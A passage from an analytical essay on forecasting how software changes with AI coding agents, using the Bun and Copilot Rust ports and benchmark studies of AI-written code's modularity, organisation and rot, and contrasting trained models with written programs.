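Some features, such as how fast programs rot, don't have a long enough record to extrapolate a trend. The third method is to estimate them from a correlated feature that the forecaster expects to change.

Call the feature that will change X and the one to forecast Y. The standard formula is

expected Y = mean of Y + ρ × (σY/σX) × (change in X)

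Here ρ is the correlation between the two features, which runs from −1 to 1, and σX and σY are their standard deviations, which measure how far programs typically are from the average. The change in X is measured from today's mean. The ratio σY/σX converts units, for example from lines of code to hours of work.

If ρ is 0.5 and X rises by three standard deviations, Y should rise by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations. The remaining uncertainty about Y has a spread of √(1 − ρ²) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations. A 95 per cent range for Y therefore runs from 0.2 standard deviations below today's mean to 3.2 above it, so Y might not rise at all even after such a large change in X.

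That range is too narrow because it assumes that the forecaster knows ρ exactly. If ρ comes from 63 programs, the number Boehm used for COCOMO, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.29 to 0.67, and the central forecast for Y could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.0. The forecaster also has to assume that the relation stays linear three standard deviations above the mean, where there are few data. If X follows a bell curve, only about one program in 740 lies that far above the mean.

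A correlation also describes differences between programs, while the forecast is about a change that affects all of them. Suppose programs with many developers have long manuals because programs with many users have both. If AI reduces the number of developers but not the number of users, there is no reason to expect shorter manuals.

### Five changes to feed in

Hanson planned to use this method in the second year of his project. In 2026 a forecaster's inputs might be cheaper hardware, cheaper code-writing, larger and longer-lived systems, and fewer people reading the code.

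One reader who answered Hanson in 2016 had already worked through how cheaper hardware affects software. When computers were expensive, it often made sense to spend programmers' time on speed, even if this produced closely coupled parts that nobody else could change. As computing became cheap relative to programmers, close coupling fell out of favour. Individual processors had also nearly stopped getting faster, so extra power came from using more of them at once. The forecast is that future software will consist of loosely coupled parts that run in parallel.

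But this relation depends on the cost of programming relative to the cost of hardware. If AI makes programming cheaper faster than hardware gets cheaper, developers should go back to spending effort on speed, and some have. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, is replacing the shared code of its mobile apps with two separate versions, one for each kind of phone, partly for better performance.

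As writing code gets cheaper, there should also be more programs, many of them custom software with a single user or owner. Companies have mostly adapted general programs because writing their own cost too much. But in 2026 Anthropic replaced Git, the standard system for storing code and tracking changes, with its own system, Scion. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* attributes Scion's advantage to its fit with one company's needs. Unlike Git, Scion doesn't have to work for people who are offline or belong to different organisations. It needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the machinery Anthropic had built around Git.

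In the COCOMO model, effort per line of code rises with a system's size. Developers can avoid some of the extra effort by dividing a system into modules, so larger systems should have more modules.

If programmers replaced a program's lines as fast as they replaced those of Linux 2.6.0, about 1.4 per cent of the original lines would be left after twenty years. An AI system that stays in service that long should therefore keep its name and perhaps its interfaces, but almost none of its original code.

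As fewer people read code, developers have less reason to arrange it for human readers and will probably check what a program does instead of reading it. Anthropic's engineers already review the purpose of each change to Scion instead of every line. But Code Simplicity's *Does code quality even matter anymore?* argues that an AI model, like a person, can understand a complicated system only as a set of component parts. If so, code may stay modular even if it loses its comments and tidy names.

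The five forecasts cannot just be added, because the changes overlap. Suppose a program's size and age each have a correlation of 0.5 with the cost of changing it, and a correlation of 0.6 with each other. If both rise by one standard deviation, adding the separate forecasts gives a rise of 1.0 standard deviations in the cost. The correct figure is 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.63. Old programs tend to be large, so adding the forecasts counts part of the effect twice. The inputs can also conflict. If writing code is cheap enough, owners may replace a program long before it is twenty years old.

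### Two rewrites

The relation between size and effort is the best-studied correlation in software, so it should show the method at its strongest. For a program of 535,000 lines that solves a familiar kind of problem, COCOMO gives

2.4 × 535^1.05 ≈ 1,760 person-months

or about 146 person-years. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator moved it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, as Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He was the only engineer on the job and supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once.

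Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because someone had released it twice or forgotten to. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. The reader who reasoned from cheaper hardware in 2016 had also predicted this kind of move. He expected demand for reliability to grow, and thought the easiest way to meet it was to use languages that make whole classes of errors impossible.

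Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Other copies of Claude worked out when each piece of memory should be released. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked at first. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked on the failing tests. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on every platform. On one platform, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks.

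GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, did a similar port more slowly. It moved the program that runs its Copilot coding assistant from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. The team moved one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). GitHub's publicity credited one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the new program to others.

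| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size used in the formula | 535,000 lines of Zig | 800,000 lines of Rust |
| COCOMO estimate for a new program | 146 person-years | About 223 person-years |
| Engineer's estimate for the same port by hand | 3 engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Actual duration | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Lead engineer's own time | 11 days | About 3 weeks |
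| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |

Eleven days is 0.36 of a month, so the formula's estimate for Bun is nearly 5,000 times the human time that Sumner reports.

### A fairer baseline

Most of that factor comes from the project being a port, not from AI. Boehm fitted the formula to new projects, in which people had to decide what the program should do, design it and find the flaws in the design. In a port, people can learn most of this from the working original. Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* compares the fixes that collect in old code to scar tissue. Rewriting a program from scratch loses these fixes, while a port keeps them in the program's behaviour and tests.

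The formula may also overestimate the effort that went into the original. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year. He began using Zig in April 2021, about five years before the port, and the formula's 146 person-years would have required 29 people working full time over that period. The formula was already a poor match for the open-source projects that Fernández-Ramil's team studied.

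Line counts also distort the estimate. The Rust version of Bun had about 780,000 lines in July 2026. Putting that number in the formula gives 218 person-years instead of 146, for a program that does practically the same things.

A better baseline is the labor the same port would take without AI. Sumner estimates that it would take three engineers about a year, or 36 person-months, which is about a fiftieth of the formula's figure. The 11 days of one engineer's time is about a hundredth of Sumner's estimate.

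The saving in money is much smaller. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year. Three engineers would cost $750,000 for a year, while the port cost $165,000 for the AI and about $7,500 for Sumner's time. The AI made the port a little over four times cheaper. If the "whole team" in Toub's estimate means five people, GitHub's port would have cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million by hand. Toub's three weeks and the AI cost about $134,000, which is 9 to 19 times cheaper, not counting his teammates' time.

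| Baseline for Bun | Saving |
|---|---|
| COCOMO estimate, in human time | Nearly 5,000-fold |
| Port by hand, in human time | About 100-fold |
| Port by hand, in money | About 4-fold |

Nobody has checked the estimates of what the ports would have cost without AI, because neither would have happened without it. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to do nothing and keep fixing the bugs. Engineers often underestimate how long their projects will take, and if the port by hand had needed six person-years, the saving in money would be nearly ninefold. But both engineers work for companies that sell the AI tools they used. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

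Critics also dispute how much Sumner finished in 11 days. A commenter in the Ziggit forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* said that a traditional rewrite would have ended with code written the way Rust programmers normally write it, whereas Bun still has that work to do. This is fair, because Sumner deliberately made the new code resemble the old and left the tidying for later.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how tests that missed so many bugs in the old code could be enough to approve a million lines that nobody had reviewed. The tests can only show that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself, and he reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then stopped working), all since fixed. Anthropic has used the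 new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. The port was good enough to use, but the 11 days don't include the work done after the merge.

The speedup was smaller for a smaller port. In February 2026, Simon Willison (2026) quoted the developer who had moved part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, to Rust. The port took two weeks and produced 25,000 lines, and the developer thought it would have taken "multiple months" by hand. He chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small instructions. If "multiple months" means three to six, the port was 6 to 13 times faster than by hand.

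Scion was a new design, with no original to copy. Seven people built it in five months, along with a code review tool and several related systems, for a total of 35 person-months. A similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years. A team of at least eight would have spent at least 384 person-months, about 11 times as much. Google's version was harder, as Second Thoughts acknowledges, so the true saving may be smaller. But the comparison suggests that AI can also save a lot of work on new software when skilled engineers make the design decisions.

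A program's size can also become a less reliable guide to what it does. In 2026 the coding company Cursor described an experiment in which AI agents wrote 1.3 million lines of a web browser in six days. Writing that much code would take 372 person-years by the COCOMO estimate. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the browser could display some real websites but had many bugs and used several components written by other people. A million lines was fairly good evidence that a program did a lot when people wrote every line, but it is weaker evidence now that agents can write that many in a week.

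### When the cause of a correlation goes away

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to predict the effects of their policies. The models relied on patterns in past data, such as unemployment tending to be low when inflation was high. Lucas argued that these patterns depend on how people make decisions, which changes when policy changes. If a government raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation, and the pattern could disappear. This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, implies more generally that a relation observed under one regime may not hold under another.

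Software rot shows how the critique applies to programs. Suppose that each year since a program's last rewrite adds 2 units to its yearly maintenance cost, and that a rewrite costs R units. An owner who rewrites every T years pays R/T a year for rewriting and, on average, an extra T a year for maintenance. The total

R/T + T

is lowest when T = √R. If a rewrite costs 100 units, owners rewrite every ten years, and researchers who measure a typical program find that rot costs it 10 units a year.

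Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a rewrite to 1 unit. Owners then rewrite every year, and rot costs 1 unit a year. A forecaster using the old measurements would predict ten times too much rot. Each program still decays at the same rate, but the old measurements also depended on how long owners put up with the decay, and AI shortened that time.

Old advice about rewriting software has the same problem. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, and for two decades programmers repeated the rule that one should never rewrite. Danjou still thinks Spolsky was right about starting from nothing, but says people also applied the rule to ports because both used to take a year. The rule relied on a correlation between the work needed for each, which AI has weakened by making porting quick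 while redesigning still takes longer.

Programming language is another example. A large program used to stay in the language it was first written in, so its age was a good guide to its language. Sumner says the choice was a one-way decision "until very recently". In Willison's record of the reaction to Bun, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto says that projects used to be locked into their languages but increasingly are not, and that Bun could now switch from Rust as easily as it switched from Zig.

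### Relations that should last longer

A forecaster can judge how likely a relation is to hold by asking what causes it and whether AI changes that cause. Size and cost were related partly because typing and correcting half a million lines took so much effort, and AI has removed most of that effort. The need to check that a program does what people want is harder to remove, because somebody has to know what they want.

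In the rewriting model, suppose that writing accounts for 90 of the 100 units a rewrite costs and checking for the other 10. If AI makes only the writing a hundred times cheaper, a rewrite costs 10.9 units and owners rewrite every 3.3 years. If checking also became a hundred times cheaper, they would rewrite every year. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* (2026) says that coding agents make it possible to rewrite a program every week, and asks whether that would make sense. In this model, weekly rewrites would make sense only if the whole cost of a rewrite, including checking, fell about 270,000-fold.

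The ports cost little partly because other people had already done much of the work needed to check them. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. New software often has no existing standard to check it against. Engineer's Codex gives the example of how a user interface should feel, which developers usually find out by trial and error. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, a programmer's essay about reviewing a fifteen-year-old system of over a million lines, argues that having one agent review another doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still specify exactly what the system should do. Sumner's experience shows that AI reviewers can do a lot once that specification exists.

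Writing code faster therefore tends to move the delay to checking it. *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (GitLab, 2026) reports that over the past year GitLab's customers sent in 50 per cent more batches of code but ran only 40 per cent more of the automated pipelines that test and release it, or about 7 per cent fewer pipelines per batch. This is only mild evidence, because GitLab sells tools for this problem and its customers may have cut unnecessary pipelines. At Anthropic, the first obstacle was instead the system for storing code, which the company says became its biggest development bottleneck as accepted changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September.

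In 2016, one of Hanson's readers went further and argued that progress in software would slow down once software slightly exceeded human ability, because no method can verify every possible program. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer only needs to check one particular program and can write it to be easy to check.

The need for coordination has also partly persisted with AI agents. If cost per line rises with size because more people have to agree, the rise should disappear when agents replace those people. But when Sumner started all his agents at once, they began undoing each other's work within about two minutes. He had to forbid certain commands and divide the agents into four groups with separate copies of the code. Settling these rules and boundaries took him hours, whereas a company might have needed months of meetings.

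AI can make a program much easier to rewrite, but dependencies should continue to make changes difficult because other programs will still rely on the old behaviour. Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on everything it observably does, whatever its documentation promises. In Bun's port, a placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from about 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed.

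Developers of new software also have lasting reasons to depend on other people's code. Scion stores its records in Spanner, a database service run by Google, even though its makers could have had Claude write a database. Large shared services cost less to run per user, and if a bug in Scion scrambled its data, Anthropic would be much more likely to recover it from a store that many companies have tested for years. Second Thoughts expects that, for some time, most custom software will be built on older services shared by many owners.

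## A test of the third method: code written by programs

The author of software is one feature that is clearly changing, because programs now write a large share of new code. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to infer how modular, well organised and durable a piece of code should be from what had produced it and under what limits.

Besides modularity, Hanson's account relies on *abstraction*, which means replacing many similar pieces of a system with fewer, more general ones. Evolution had to use a lot of abstraction because brain tissue takes up space and energy, and software was never separated from hardware. A brain could gain an ability only by growing, losing something old or representing what it already had more compactly. Over a very long time, this produced code that is well integrated and abstract but hard to take apart. Hanson thinks this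 explains why brains tolerate local damage and why their oldest systems show little sign of rot.

Human programmers have a blank screen and plenty of memory. If they find no existing code close enough to adapt, they think for a while, start typing, and avoid tying the new code too tightly to the old. Looking for a better overall design takes too much work to be worthwhile for a program that will soon rot. Human code is therefore modular, loosely organised and quick to rot, and people keep rewriting similar systems from scratch.

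Hanson calls code written by programs "code-cubed", because he counts the brain as plain code and human-written software as code squared. He expected code-cubed to be less well integrated than human code, because programs are less well integrated than brains. Programs also write much faster than people, so they have even less reason to limit how much new code they write. He predicted that code-cubed would be more modular than human code, less well organised and quicker to rot, and that people would regenerate it instead of editing it. He thought the data to test this should already exist, but he had not found them.

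His example was the compiler, a program that translates a programmer's source code into a form the machine can run. When the source changes, programmers run the compiler again instead of editing its old output. A reader added the example of code that tools generate from a database schema, which describes the database's tables. Programmers regenerate this code whenever the schema changes and very rarely edit it by hand.

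These examples support the claim about regeneration better than the claim about rot. Compiling takes so little effort that programmers would recompile even if compiled code never rotted. And if nobody modifies compiled code, it can't rot in Hanson's sense of becoming harder to change with each modification.

### What the theory implies for language models

Hanson did not have language models in mind, and his reasoning is ambiguous when applied to them. He claims that a poorly integrated writer produces poorly integrated code, and that people are less inclined to look for a better design when new code is easy to produce. For a compiler, both claims predict poorly integrated code.

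A language model is a large, densely connected system that learned to program mostly from human code. Hanson says that a large, well-integrated brain concentrating on a chunk of code should make that chunk coherent. If the same holds for a language model, its code should be about as well integrated as a person's, and perhaps better. But a model can write a new function in less time than a person needs to find an existing one, so the claim about cost implies more sprawl and duplication than in human code. Imitation complicates the test further, because it could make a model's code look like human code even if Hanson is right about everything else.

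### Modularity

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of structure. The researchers gave nine language models 200 programs with their documentation but without the source code, and asked for new programs that behave the same way. They then compared the human originals with the code from the 207 runs that passed at least 75 per cent of the hidden tests.

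| Measure | Human original | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Median number of code files | 15 | 3 |
| Median depth of folders | 2 | 1 |
| Median number of functions (Claude Opus 4.7) | 133 | 39 |
| Average length of a function (Claude Opus 4.7) | 25 lines | 29 lines |

This is the opposite of what Hanson predicted. A smaller program needs fewer files, and some of these versions were incomplete, but size does not explain the whole gap. Dividing the medians gives about 390 lines per file for the models and about 200 for the humans. How the work was organised may matter more. The median original in the benchmark was almost eight years old and had 22 contributors, while a single agent wrote each AI version in at most six hours.

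Conway's law suggests that one agent working alone will produce less modular code than a team. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could pass parts of the job to subagents working in parallel. The teams wrote more files and shorter functions, so their code was structured more like the human originals. Newer models working alone also split their code into more files than older ones did, but into fewer than the teams did. This suggests that modularity depends on both how people organise the agents and which model they use. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from long runs on three chosen tasks, in which the researchers told the main agent to give each subagent its own module.

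A program with many files isn't modular if an edit to one file still breaks the others. In the long runs, the researchers traced 22 breaks in the teams' code to their causes, and 15 came from edits to code that every input passes through. In one case, the main agent was rebuilding a compiler and added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, so none could reveal the fault.

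In established projects, AI seems to leave the structure roughly as it was. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that had not, using 13 months of data for each. They counted "architectural smells", known structural faults such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. Relative to the comparison group, the adopters' code grew by 12.8 per cent, while their smells increased by 1.1 per cent, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7 per cent, but only because there were more lines.

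The result is less reassuring than it looks. The 95 per cent range for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. The data also cover only the first six months after adoption, and the analysis tool failed on some of the largest projects, where structure matters most.

### Organisation

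Hanson's prediction that program-written code would be less well organised has done much better. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models write programs for 36 problems and then extend their own code as the requirements changed, for 196 rounds in all. They compared the results with 473 open-source Python projects on two measures. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass,

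mass = CC × √(lines of code)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with 40 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 40 × √100 = 400, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Erosion is 400/600, or about 0.67, so two thirds of the mass is in the large function.

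The agents' programs averaged 0.68 on erosion and 0.44 on verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. The 114 hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub scored about the same as the major ones, so the human average doesn't depend on famous, carefully maintained projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. The model repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never wrote a shared function to handle them all. Hanson expected this lack of abstraction from a writer with no reason to save space.

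Some of the disorder depends on what people ask for. When the researchers' prompt listed bad habits to avoid, erosion fell by 34 to 58 per cent in three OpenAI models, but the models passed slightly fewer rounds on average and cost more to run.

Evidence from real projects shows a smaller effect in the same direction. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. After adoption, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent. But Larsen and Moghaddam point out that the code in these projects also grew by 28.6 per cent, so warnings per line rose by only about 1 per cent and complexity per line by about 10 per cent. Most of the increase therefore came from having more code. Most of these projects also adopted Cursor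 before April 2025, when its models were much weaker.

Code review may not catch the duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents often add redundant code instead of reusing existing code, and that reviewers respond neutrally or positively. But agents also do some refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) covers 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects, of which 26.1 per cent were explicitly intended as refactoring. These commits reduced the size and complexity of classes by small but statistically significant amounts.

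Averages over all agents hide large differences. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a typical change by Claude Code nests logic four levels deep, compared with three for other agents and for humans. Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor usually comment the code they add, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a human contains no comments.

The results on modularity and organisation only partly fit Hanson's theory. Duplicated code fits his claim that new code is easy to write, but programs squeezed into a few files don't. Imitation can't explain those programs, because the human programs that models learned from are more modular. One possible reason is that dividing up a small program helps little when a model can read all of it at once. Hanson's account of brains is similar, since he thinks communication within a brain is fast and easy and that brains are less modular than software.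 If that's the reason, a single agent's code should become more modular when the program is too large for the model to read at once.

### Rot

Measures of structure are only indirect evidence of rot, because Hanson's claim is about the work that later changes require. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, notes that most studies infer maintainability from properties of the code and do not track that work.

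Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, came closer to measuring maintainability. They removed the contents of some functions from existing projects and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only the versions that passed the projects' own tests. They then gave an agent the same follow-on task twice, starting once from the agent's version and once from the human original.

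The researchers tested four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent completed fewer follow-on tasks when it started from agent code than from human code, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and 64 per cent of those successes started from human code. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The best predictors were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

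This is good evidence that agent code can be harder to build on even when it passes the same tests. But the human versions came from public projects that the models may have seen in training, so familiarity could explain some of their advantage. The experiment also has only one follow-on step, so it can't show how quickly code rots.

The programs in SlopCodeBench went through three to eight rounds. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of them, compared with 53 per cent of the human projects. The average cost of a round more than doubled from the first to the last, while the share of rounds that passed the core tests fell from 65 to 36 per cent. The prompt against bad habits gave most programs a better start but did not slow the decline. Rot would produce this pattern, but the later rounds may simply have been harder, and no human worked through the same tasks.

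Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code as in human code. That figure is doubtful because it compares different amounts of change. A round adds a whole feature to a small program, while a sampled commit is to a project that may have up to two million lines.

Studies of working projects are less favourable to Hanson. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that agents and humans had added to 215 open-source projects, for at least five months after each change was accepted. Agent code went unmodified for at least as long as human code in the same projects. With each pull request counted equally, an agent's line was 17 per cent less likely than a human's to be changed at any given time. About a third of the changes to each kind of code were bug fixes.

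To check how much such results depend on the method, the same researchers then analysed nearly the same code in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). They looked separately at agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, and at Devin, which its makers sell as an autonomous engineer.

| Author of the code | Analyses in which it lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Analyses in which people or agents changed it sooner |
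|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

A single pull request contained 41.7 per cent of all Devin's lines. Across projects, Devin's code changes at 0.90 times the rate of human code if every line counts equally, but at 1.19 times the rate if every pull request counts equally. The researchers also re-ran the designs of five other studies, which had reached conflicting conclusions, and a single choice could change the result of each. For example, agent code needed fewer bug fixes than human code when keyword rules identified the fixes, and more when a language model did, though neither difference was statistically significant.

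These studies are good evidence against the idea that projects accept agent code and throw it away within weeks. They are weaker evidence about rot. A line may stay unchanged because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because programmers are afraid to touch it, and that fear would be a symptom of advanced rot. The same problem affects *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), which reports that AI-generated files receive fewer maintenance commits than human-written ones and interprets this as a sign of a lighter burden.

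The experiments are closer to what Hanson meant by rot, so they deserve more weight here, and they suggest he may be right. But they cover only a few rounds of work on small tasks, while he was writing about decay over the life of a system. Agents haven't been writing whole systems for long enough to test that.

### Editing or regenerating

Hanson's prediction that people would regenerate program-written code is right for the generators he had in mind. Rahman and colleagues left generated files out of their main analysis because projects replace them in bulk. When they included those files and third-party code copied into the projects, the share of lines in human contributions that counted as modified rose from 25.0 to 46.5 per cent.

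People treat code from language models much more like human code. Humans made 87.7 per cent of the commits that modified agent code, and when an agent made one, that agent had almost always written the code itself. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime replaced whole programs, but those programs already had years of human work in them.

One reason for the difference is that a compiler's output depends only on its input. The source code determines what the program does, so running the compiler again is safe. A language model can write a different program each time it gets the same request, and the request usually leaves most details unspecified. The finished code is then the only full record of what the program does, so people have to keep and edit it, as they do with code they wrote themselves.

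### Whether rot matters when rewriting is cheap

In the earlier model of rewriting, owners paid less for rot when rewrites were cheaper, so how fast a program rots might hardly matter. Hanson leans toward this view in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, where he says that refactoring only delays a program's end. He compares throwing out old software to replacing old firms, which he thinks keeps society healthy, and notes that half of the companies in the S&P 500 weren't in it 20 years earlier. Each rewrite can also use a newer AI model, which checks its own work more and divides its code better.

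The first argument against rewriting code is that it discards the decisions made while building the original. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives the example of someone who spends a week with an agent getting a system to behave exactly as required. Six months later, an agent asked for another change rewrites that part from scratch, without keeping any of those decisions. The new code is also unproven with real users. The essay argues that agents benefit from maintainable code in the same way people do, because they need to read and change less of a well-divided program for each task.

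There is some evidence that disorder slows projects down even when AI writes much of the code. In the projects that He and colleagues studied, adopting Cursor multiplied the lines added by three to five in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. In their statistical model, much of the later slowdown comes from accumulated warnings and complexity. The teams could in principle have asked the AI to start again, but they would have had to recheck everything, and the AI tools of the time were not good enough to rebuild most programs.

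The second objection has weakened since then, but the first still holds. How much rot matters will therefore depend on how completely someone can state what a program should do. The owner of a small tool with one user can describe it in a page and will notice mistakes immediately, so its code can be as disorderly as a compiler's output. A bank's core system has decades of rules and exceptions that may be written down only in its code, and anyone who wants to replace the system must first be able to read that code.

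## How trained models differ from written programs

A language model's behaviour comes from weights set by a training process, so nobody can read it the way someone replacing a bank's core system can read the old code. This is the strongest reason to expect forecasts from the history of software to fail. The measurements behind all three methods come from programs written in programming languages, and the trained models at the centre of today's AI may follow none of the old patterns in size, structure or cost.

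### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts with a network whose weights are random numbers. It then repeats three steps, which *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists as a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update. In the forward pass, the computer runs an example through the network and measures how wrong the prediction is. The gradient calculation finds, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The update moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

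A network with a single weight w can show the arithmetic of training. Suppose it predicts w × x, w starts at 2, and the first example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. The prediction is 4, so the squared error is 4. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.4 to 2.4. The prediction for the same example is then 4.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44.

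The second example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 2. The network predicts 2.4, which is too high, so the update lowers the weight to 2.36. This raises the error on the first example to 1.64. Both predictions depend on the same weight, so learning from one example disturbs what the network learned from the other.

A language model has billions of weights and learns from tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the stages of training for a family of six open models. In pretraining, the largest model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then did the same with about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully and came in much longer passages. In post-training, the model attempted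 tasks in settings such as a sandbox or a search engine, a checking program scored the results, and the team updated the weights to favour whatever had scored well.

If an online shop charges the wrong tax, a programmer can trace the error to the line of code that sets the rate, but no such line exists when a language model gets a tax question wrong. The program that runs the model does the same kinds of multiplication and addition for every question. The error comes from billions of weights acting together, each the sum of a huge number of tiny adjustments made during training. The training code doesn't contain the error either, since the same code with different data would have produced a different model.

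### Comparing the features

| Feature | Written program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the complexity sits | Source code | Weights |
| Modularity | Developers can plan it | Low inside the model |
| How people change it | They edit the code | They train it on more examples |
| Testing | Check each part and trace failures to a line | Sample many answers and count the bad ones |
| Scope | Mostly what the developers planned | Broad, depending on the training data |
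| Decay | Each modification makes the next one harder | Fixed weights go out of date, and more training can disturb old behaviour |
| Cost of making | Mostly programmers' time | A great deal of computing |
| Cost of running | Usually tiny per task | Noticeable on every task |

The core of a training program fits on a few pages, although the K2 team published 17 code repositories for preparing data, training and evaluation. The weights of its largest model take up 758 gigabytes. At 40 bytes a line, the 31.4 million lines of the Linux kernel would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, so the model is roughly 600 times as large. But bytes are a poor measure of a model's size, as lines are of a program's. For example, the team also offers a version that stores each weight in one byte instead of two, which halves the file but leaves the number of weights the same.

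Even the number of weights can be misleading, because many large models use only a small part of them at a time. A mixture-of-experts model has many of its weights in groups called experts, and a small routing network selects a few experts for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which covers Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, give the figures for two of the largest open-weight models.

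| Model | Weights | Weights used for each token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, dense version | 32 billion | 32 billion | 100% |
| K2-Horizon, largest version | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. These experts aren't modules in the programmer's sense, because nobody assigned tax law to one and French grammar to another.

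Written software takes a lot of labour to make but few resources to copy or run. Trained models also need few resources to copy, but they take a lot of computing to make and run. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI needed about 56 days on 1,024 graphics chips for its 32-billion-weight model, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. But the final training runs for all the Olmo 3 models took only about 1.5 million of the project's roughly 13.2 million chip-hours, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Generating synthetic training data took another 4.9 million, on a different type of chip. The remaining 6.8 million or so went mostly to development, so the developers, like programmers, spent most of their effort on attempts that they did not ship.

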